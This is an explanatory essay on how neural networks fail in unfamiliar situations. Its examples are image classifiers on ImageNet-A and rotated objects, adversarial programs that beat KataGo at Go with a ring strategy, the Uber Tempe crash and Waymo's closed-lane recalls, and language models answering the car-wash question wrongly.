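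The important finding about ImageNet-A is that other networks also failed on photographs chosen because ResNet-50 failed on them. DenseNet-121, a classifier that played no part in the selection, got about 2% right. Ordinary classifiers score at least 90% on normal pictures of the same classes, and the researchers estimate that their graduate students scored about 90% on ImageNet-A. The 2% doesn't measure accuracy on everyday photographs, because the researchers discarded the easy ones. When they filtered photographs of dragonflies, ResNet-50 failed on only 11% of them.

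Many of the errors came from shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Classifiers associated snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Training ResNet-50 on about ten times as many pictures raised its score from 2.2% to 11.4%, and the best of the newer designs that Hendrycks and colleagues tested reached 28.2%. Adversarial training, which protects against tiny changes to pixels, lowered the score to 1.7%.

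### Sudden for one picture, gradual on average

Lohn objected that accuracy usually declines gradually as pictures get worse. His curves were averages, so the question is what happens to single pictures. The best-known test of degraded images cannot answer it. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, including fog, blur and noise, to ImageNet pictures at five strengths each. The score for one kind of damage is:

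corruption error = sum of the network's error rates at the five strengths ÷ sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same strengths

Adding up errors across the five strengths of damage hides how accuracy declines as the damage gets worse, but the score shows that accuracy and resistance to damage can develop separately. ResNet-50's average corruption error is 76.7%, so it makes about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged pictures. But it also makes far fewer errors on undamaged ones (23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's ordinary error rate before dividing by AlexNet's result, ResNet-50 scored 105%, meaning it lost slightly more accuracy to the damage than AlexNet, a network several years older.

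A companion test, ImageNet-P, turns each picture into a sequence of more than 30 frames, with a barely noticeable change from one frame to the next, and measures how often the network's top label changes between neighbouring frames. When the change was a slight rescaling, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, switched labels between 15.6% of neighbouring frames. Over 30 steps, that is four to five switches per picture.

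A classifier has to choose a label, so if a picture changes enough, the label must switch at some point, even if the classifier's confidence changes smoothly. One switch is therefore not a fault, but several switches while an object only grows or shrinks are harder to excuse. Some of them are probably trivial, since ImageNet has many similar classes and the count includes a switch from one terrier to another, but others are not. The classifiers that Hendrycks and colleagues tested labelled pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

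Alcorn and colleagues measured the same instability in 3D. They started from random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly and changed one setting at a time. The smallest change that produced an error was typically a rotation of 8 to 10 degrees or a sideways shift of two pixels. Many of these starting poses were probably unusual already, so the model may still correctly label a school bus seen from the front after a larger turn.

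These results are compatible with Lohn's gentle curves. They support the charge of suddenness for labels, but less clearly for confidence, which ImageNet-P ignores.

### People and newer models

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people as well as AI models, which the earlier work had not done. They made 147 pictures of 51 objects, some upright and some rotated, and asked 24 people and 12 AI models to choose the correct one of two labels for each picture. The wrong label came from the guesses of another classifier, EfficientNet. Random guessing would score 50%.

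| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

The researchers chose nearly half of the rotated pictures because EfficientNet had misclassified them, which makes the test somewhat unfair to machines. The five classifiers averaged 80% on the other rotated pictures, still well below people. The pictures also have no background, so neither people nor classifiers could use the setting as a clue.

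People needed time to do well. With only 40 milliseconds to look, they scored about as low as the classifiers but made different mistakes. Every classifier called a rotated stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people got it right even at a glance. With so little time, people confused a jellyfish with a lampshade, which has a similar outline, but the classifiers did not. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on detail, though the study did not vary the two separately.

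Larger training sets have closed part of the gap. EfficientNet, whose training used 300 million extra images, failed on 14.5% of random rotations in an earlier test, while Inception-v3 failed on 97% of poses. The Inception-v3 test was harder, though, because Alcorn and colleagues also moved their objects around and further away. More data alone doesn't seem to be enough. The best of the five classifiers was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, and its accuracy still fell from 100% on upright objects to 70.1% on rotated ones. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) explains that to close the gap, developers would need a huge number of pictures of objects in odd poses, which are hard to collect.

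The results for the two Gemini models show that a neural network can come close to human accuracy on this test, but not how. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that a chatbot, like a person, can look at the picture again in light of the two labels, whereas a classifier's scores are fixed before the labels are offered. The GPT and Claude models could do this too but did worse, so that can't be the whole explanation.

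These chatbots all date from 2024, and their successors may do better on rotated objects. Evidence from 2026 is less direct. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) still treat confident errors as an unsolved problem for image classifiers, and they consider classifiers most vulnerable to them on natural photographs like those in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

*GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether chatbots can combine local cues into a whole figure, the kind of skill that Ollikka and colleagues think networks lack. On the same 60 items, two people averaged 66.7%, while Qwen3.7-Plus scored 30.0%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.3% and GPT-5.5 18.3%. Two people are a small sample, and the gap varies by task. On one of the benchmark's 12 kinds of puzzle, the best model scored 88%, while people averaged 71%.

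## Superhuman Go programs beaten by a simple strategy

People beat most of the networks in the tests on odd poses, but making networks more capable may not eliminate such mistakes. The best programs for the board game Go are far stronger than any human player, and they learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win, which ought to expose their weak points. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, built a program that beginners can beat but that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

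### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and removes its stones. An empty crossing enclosed by a group is an eye. A group with two separate eyes is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both with a single move. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

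David Wu, who created KataGo, explains how it works in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a board position and produces plausible next moves and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. KataGo then searches by trying those moves and the likely replies, and uses the network to assess the positions that follow. If a move that looked good leads to bad positions, its rating falls. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

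KataGo plays better with search than its network does alone, so its games against itself contain better moves than the network would choose. The network learns to predict those moves, which improves each new round of search. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked was superhuman at 128 search visits per move and much stronger than the best human players at 4,096.

### Training an attacker

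The attacking program learned in nearly the same way, but from games against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies during search, so Wang and colleagues needed to run the network on any position they chose, but they didn't need its weights. The attacker started with random play, so its first opponents were early, weak versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, the researchers switched to later versions and gave them more search.

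The first successful attacker made KataGo pass too early. The attacker took one corner and left stray stones in the area KataGo controlled. Human players would normally treat those stones as lost, but under the computer scoring rules that KataGo used, they kept KataGo from scoring the area around them. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too and won. In 250 games without search, KataGo's estimated chance of winning after its last move was always above 99.5%, yet it won only 1.2% of the games.

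This trick depended heavily on the scoring rules and was easy to block. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it still had moves to make outside its secure territory, and the attacker then lost every game. But they then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and the new attacker found a different weakness that did not involve passing.

### The circular group

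Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which KataGo played black with 1,600 visits per move. The attacker opened poorly, and before move 10 KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90%. A strong human player would have agreed. At move 20 the attacker started to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board, where they looked dead. Elsewhere the attacker stayed near the edges, and KataGo took most of the centre.

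From move 74, the attacker used the four stones to draw KataGo into surrounding them. Over more than a hundred moves, KataGo's stones formed a single connected group in the shape of a ring, which the attacker gradually surrounded from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that a person with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere. After that, KataGo could no longer save the ring, and it lost the game as a result.

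KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning gave almost no warning of these losses. They were typically above 99% until shortly before the end, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. The attacker's network was less confident about who would win, and its estimates changed much more slowly. A neural network can therefore learn to judge these positions better than KataGo's did.

When the attacker lost, the cause was often its own weak play. A Go expert on the team studied ten of these losses and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in all of them. In four of those games, the attacker could have captured the ring but didn't.

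### More search helps, but not enough

Search should protect KataGo, since a program that looks far enough ahead will reach the capture and see that the network was wrong. These are the attacker's results against KataGo without the rule on passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
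| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they could be off by more than ten percentage points, but the trend is clear. Even with ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo lost most of its games.

To see why search helped only partly, the team's Go expert found the last position KataGo could still have won in each of ten lost games. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. However, those games were against an earlier attacker that had trained against less search. The final attacker's wins depended on mistakes made further ahead of the capture. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the decisive mistake came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 for the earlier attacker. Wang and colleagues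 also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

Training the final attacker took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. That is too much for a casual opponent, but far less than it would take to train a rival from scratch by the same method.

The attacker got these results despite playing Go poorly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. In more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, the attacker earned a beginner's rank of about 17 kyu. The comparison is a little unfair to the attacker because it was still using KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. Even so, a single ranking by strength can't describe these results, since a beginner beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats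 every human professional.

### A person learns the attack

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that the best human players almost never beat. These rates are low partly because the attacker was still predicting KataGo's moves, and the other programs often played different ones.

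Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then did much better himself, playing without help from a computer. He set up a small group for the program to surround, encircled the ring that formed, and made its capture certain before the program defended. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, which was based on KataGo. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. *Human games*, a collection of his game records, also lists six wins in nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other players have since used the attack against several programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

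In one respect, this failure is more troubling than the one with altered photographs. People can't see the changes that make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon, and they need a computer to find them. In Go, every stone is visible and every move is legal. Someone who has learned the strategy can carry out the attack and explain to a novice how to avoid it.

### What the network misjudges

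Wu says in the interview that nobody is entirely sure why networks make this mistake. He thinks they learn rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for loops. One such rule is that an eye is usually false, meaning the opponent can eventually destroy it, if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonally next to it. But a group that forms a loop can survive with two eyes that both look false by this rule, a shape players call a two-headed dragon. It confuses people at first too, but they usually understand it once somebody explains it.

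Wu has also suggested that the network miscounts liberties. KataGo's network is convolutional, so most of its calculations combine information from neighbouring points and pass the result on, layer by layer. A simple way to count a group's liberties would be for each stone to add its own liberties to the totals arriving from either side. Suppose ten stones in a line have one liberty each. The fifth stone receives 4 from its left and 5 from its right, adds its own, and gets the correct total of 10. If the stones form a ring instead, counts from the other nine can arrive from both directions, and the total becomes 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. The network would then treat a group that is about to die as if it had plenty of liberties.

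Nobody has confirmed that KataGo counts in this way, but there is good evidence that the loop itself causes the error. Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game and broke the loop by changing the colour of one stone. The change moved the score by at most one point and did not affect any group's liberties, the safety of the stones or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo still gave a dramatically different evaluation.

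A method that works for ordinary groups but fails for large rings is a shortcut, like a classifier's association of snow with shovels. Self-play did little to correct it because large rings rarely form when two strong programs play each other. KataGo learned mostly from the positions that it and similar opponents tended to create, and a weak player with an odd plan created different ones. This left it exploitable, although idealised forms of self-play lead in theory to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

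### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether three defences could remove the weakness, and trained new attackers against each one. They wanted a program that avoided mistakes a person could easily correct, and that no attacker trained with little compute could reliably beat.

Wu introduced the first defence in December 2022. Since then, a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, have started from positions in which a ring attack is already under way. This form of adversarial training soon stopped the original attacker from winning. But a retrained attacker, still using rings, won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits against the KataGo network of December 2023. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives its win rate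 at 65,536 visits as 27%.

Wu had expected some weakness to remain. Posting as lightvector in the forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he explained that an earlier retrained network had improved mostly in positions close to the final capture. Later networks would have to learn step by step to recognise the danger earlier. Until then, an attacker could still win by making the loss inevitable many moves before the capture.

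Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that needed no ring. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would normally capture one back at once. The attacker arranges the board so that this recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. Wu found that the network's output in such positions did not change when he changed the rule on repetition. His best guess is that the network never properly learned a rule that almost never affects the result. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but did less well against deeper search.

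The second defence was a contest in nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained against the latest attacker until its results stopped improving, and the attacker then trained against the new defender. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat the attackers it had already met. But the ninth attacker won 90% of its games against the final defender, after training with 26% as much computing power. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker outside the nine rounds, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

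For the third defence, the researchers replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which a single layer can pass information between any two points on the board. If the problem came only from passing information between neighbouring points, this design should have avoided it. The new program reached roughly the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals. A retrained attacker beat it 78% of the time, again using rings. Even the original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits.

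| Defender | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Final defender after nine rounds | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Final defender after nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
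| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% and 56% figures at 65,536 visits come from different attackers, so the rise doesn't mean that KataGo got worse between December and May. The transformer result makes Wu's counting explanation incomplete at best. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect self-play training, because all these programs learned mainly from opponents much like themselves. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

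These results are somewhat encouraging for defenders. In the nine-round contest, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, if researchers can find ways to produce them with less computing power.

### Newer networks

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 paper by Ju, Wu and colleagues, suggests that alternating convolutional layers with transformer layers can reduce the weakness. They tested this design on 24 of the original attacker's games, and what they call the attack probability fell from 70.44% for a purely convolutional network to 23.91% for the mixed one. But this attack was an old one, and all three of Tseng and colleagues' defences also did well against old attacks before new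 ones beat them.

In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he still calls the underlying problem unsolved. Rings can differ in size, liberties, eyes, and the groups fighting around them, and these features combine in too many ways for anyone to supply examples of them all. A network seems to need examples of most of the combinations, while a person can often grasp the idea from a few.

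KataGo is moving to transformers. On 29 July 2026, its developers released the first official version to support them, describing the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. They also plan to use transformers in the main training run. The earlier transformer's defeats are a reason not to assume that the change will remove the weakness, but that program was weaker than KataGo and had far less training. A fairer test would be to train a new attacker against the 2026 networks.

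The lesson for other systems is limited. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and large rings are so rare in normal play that someone reviewing an ordinary game with KataGo has little reason to worry. But reliability should have been easier to achieve in Go than in most areas. The rules are fixed, a player has at most 361 places to put a stone, and KataGo faced an opponent at every move of its training. Although KataGo was very strong on average, it still made a mistake that a beginner could have avoided. Amateurs and professionals had relied on it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness until they trained a program to look for one.

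## Driverless cars in situations they had not met

Driverless cars cover so many miles on public roads that, unlike KataGo, they run into odd situations without an attacker. Their mistakes can also kill people. Their failures are harder to trace to a neural network, because the network is only one part of the car. Other software predicts where the objects labelled by the network will go, plans a route around them and works the brakes, and the company decides how closely people supervise the car.

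### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system, which was in control at the time. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

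The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a goal typical of its label. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. The software gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary.

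Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its previous positions. Suppose a woman is 6 metres from a car's lane and, a second later, 4.5 metres from it. She is approaching at 1.5 metres per second and will reach the lane in three more seconds. If the software discards the first position, it cannot calculate her speed or direction.

The NTSB's timeline shows how often this happened in Tempe:

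| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
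| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

Just after the software changed her label, it had no history to work from, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. Once it had kept a label long enough to build up a new history, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles do. It did not predict that she would cross. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her on the right, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

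The changing labels resemble those of ResNet-18, which often switched labels when a picture was only slightly rescaled. Several changes in four seconds could have served as a warning that the system had not identified the object. The label "other" could have been a warning too. Uber's system, unlike an ordinary image classifier, had a class for "none of these", but its software assumed that an unknown object wasn't moving.

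### What the network got wrong and what people chose

Of the system's failures, the wrong labels are the one a neural network most plausibly caused, but the evidence is incomplete. The NTSB writes that the system never labelled the woman a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and its design made no allowance for jaywalkers. Elsewhere in the same report, the NTSB writes that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. The design is responsible for the label in the first explanation, but only for the predicted path in the second. The timeline gives no confidence for any label, so it can't show whether the network was confidently wrong or had scored several labels almost equally.

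She might have died even if the software had labelled her correctly. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only by tracking her movement, and only if it kept labelling her a pedestrian. Uber knew that people might cross there. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber trained operators to watch for them.

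Uber had also programmed the software not to brake hard for the first second after it recognised an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. In this crash, the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator was supposed to step in, but no alarm sounded when the one-second pause began.

Removing the pause would not have been enough to stop the car in time. Uber capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed, so the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to go from zero to the maximum. In the 1.2 seconds available, they could have taken only about 8 mph off the car's speed of 43 mph. The software was also designed to use maximum braking only if that would prevent a collision, not to make an unavoidable one less severe. So when the pause ended, it sounded an alert and planned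 a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched this off whenever its experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car's standard braking system would probably have saved her life or made the impact much less severe, however Uber's network had classified her.

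Supervision failed as well. Uber had put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, when it cut the number to one. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that it had ever reviewed hers. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's actions and weak state oversight as contributing factors.

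After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the object's label changed, allowed for jaywalking, and braked without the pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. But it also labelled the woman correctly, so it is unclear from the simulation how much of the improvement came from better labelling and how much from the other changes.

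### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat to correct mistakes. In 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction.

Waymo described the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo took its cars off freeways and recalled 3,871 of them, which meant updating their software. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

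The update didn't solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, but three days later, three cars drove into coned-off freeway lanes. The next day, another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

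On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a spokesman who said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. He said Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. The ban will remain until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

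Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, and on 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One was for the closed lanes, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

Waymo's explanation for the spring incidents does not establish what part the network played. Waymo wrote in its filing that the software put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone, so it did not commit to either explanation. The space for the cause of the defect is blank. A network may well have caused a failure to recognise the zone, since that would be an error of perception. Wrong priorities would be an error in choosing what to do, and could come from a network, a hand-written rule or both.

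Waymo responded by improving the recognition of construction zones, giving them higher priority, and making its cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. It also made more use of information about planned closures and of remote human assistance. Because Waymo made so many changes at once, outsiders can't tell which one addressed the cause.

The November recall notice points more towards perception, describing the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). This could still mean either that the software missed the cones or that it detected every cone but didn't infer that together they closed the lane.

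A driverless car may detect floodwater and still drive into it. In an earlier recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo told NHTSA that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. A recall over school buses, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, covers only software released from 20 August 2025 until an update on 5 November. This suggests that a new release introduced the fault, either through a retrained network or through ordinary code.

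The public evidence about the Tempe crash is much stronger than the evidence about Waymo. Investigators obtained the Uber car's data and published the sequence of labels, which shows that perception failed, though not why. For the Waymo incidents involving closed lanes, the filings give only the company's summary of what went wrong. The incidents show that the whole driving system is brittle in some situations, but they are weak evidence about whether its neural networks are.

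### Safer on average

According to Waymo's crash statistics, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. They were also involved in 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

Waymo's figure includes every crash that involved contact with one of its moving or stopped cars and a reported injury, whoever was at fault, but not crashes involving its parked cars. The human figure comes from police records and estimates of miles driven. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who developed the comparison, matched the vehicle types, road types and locations to Waymo's. Two adjustments then make the comparison fairer:

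- Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them.
- Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, so Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most.

Without the first adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The reduction varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. The human rate is an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would probably do better.

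These statistics are compatible with the freeway failures. The human benchmark covers only surface streets, so it can't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than people on freeways. The closed-lane incidents also injured nobody, so a count of injury crashes would omit them even if it included freeways, although each one could have put workers in danger.

Even a crash count that covered every road could hide a serious weakness. People have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on average. Suppose that in one mile out of every 10,000, a driverless car meets a situation that raises its crash rate to 20 times that average. Those miles would add 3.77 × 20 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.008, crashes per million miles. Waymo's overall rate would rise from 0.67 to about 0.68, and its cars would still have 82% fewer injury crashes than people. Using average accuracy to defend relying on AI for facts has the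 same limitation.

Waymo's cars can be safer than human drivers overall, even if they sometimes misinterpret a line of cones that most drivers would understand, because they avoid many common human errors, such as driving drunk, texting or falling asleep at the wheel. At human crash rates, they would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. They had two injury crashes involving no other vehicle, compared with 72 expected at human rates.

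People drive into closed lanes too, and a fair comparison would need their rate per freeway mile as well as Waymo's. But Waymo's errors cluster in a way that ordinary human errors do not. Seven cars entered construction zones on one day in May and three on one day in November, probably because cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. A human error such as driving drunk does not make the next driver more likely to do the same. Because the cars share software, a good fix can reach the whole fleet within weeks, as the June update did, but an incomplete fix leaves every car with the same weakness.

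Someone choosing between a Waymo and a human-driven taxi for a trip across San Francisco has good reason to go by the average injury rate. But that rate doesn't measure how often the cars drive through traffic cones, which a worker repairing a freeway needs to know.

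## Language models misled by one detail in a question

Outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's cars missed the traffic cones or misinterpreted them. Researchers can tell such errors apart more easily in language models, because they can reword a question or ask about one fact separately. If rewording changes the answer, the model is sensitive to wording. If the model can't state the relevant fact even when asked directly, it lacks the knowledge. If it can state the fact but doesn't apply it to the task, it fails to use knowledge it has. All three faults can produce the same confident wrong answer, but they have different remedies.

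### The car wash question

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away. He asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, according to Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

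In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked 53 models the question and had them choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first run, 42 chose "walk", typically because 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five models were right every time, 33 were wrong every time, and the other 15 varied.

The repeats also showed that some correct answers were lucky. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, answered "drive" on the first run. Its explanation was that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten repeats it gave the same explanation but answered "walk" every time.

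Wunderlich published the test on the website of Opper, a company that gives businesses access to AI models. The article recommends supplying models with more context, which Opper's product does, so the company had a commercial interest in showing that models fail without it. But Opper released the full data, and independent researchers have since found the same error.

Opper also had the polling company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven of the 53 models did better than that over ten runs, and GPT-5 did about as well, with seven right answers. Wunderlich had expected more people to get it right. Some respondents may have tapped a button without thinking, so 71.5% probably underestimates how well people do when the answer matters to them. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a wrong answer shows a failure to understand what a car wash is.

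Later tests gave mixed results. In May 2026 the blogger chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, tried a version with a distance of 100 feet in ordinary chat apps, and 21 of 51 runs failed. GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 recommended walking with extended reasoning off and driving with it on, while GPT-5.4 recommended walking either way. DeepSeek R1 failed in April but passed in May, and Mistral's new default model did worse than the one it replaced. The blogger ran each setting only once, and Wunderlich's repeated runs show how much a single run can mislead.

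By then the question was also famous, so developers may have trained their models on it, deliberately or not. Asking new questions of the same kind is a better check. When researchers did this with versions of ten models available in July 2026, the models often still failed. None of these tests included the leading models of that autumn, such as GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show whether the newest models have the same weakness.

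### How the distance outweighs the purpose

The July test comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, who first examined how the distance affects the answer. They used seven models with public weights, which let them calculate the probability of each answer instead of collecting many samples. As with a classifier that has two labels, the answer depends on a gap between two scores:

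gap = ln(probability of "walk") − ln(probability of "drive")

A positive gap means the model favours walking. Li and colleagues measured the gap at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. The gap fell with distance along nearly the same curve for both trips, and the need for the car only moved the car wash curve down by a roughly constant amount. If a model had treated the car's presence as a requirement, the gap for the car wash would have been negative at every distance.

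As an invented example, suppose that the gap for a coffee shop is 8 at 100 metres and 3 at one kilometre, and that needing the car lowers it by 4. For the car wash, the gap is then 4 at 100 metres, so the model recommends walking with 98% confidence. At one kilometre the gap is −1, so the model recommends driving with 73% confidence. This answer is right, but the model reaches it mainly because the walk is long.

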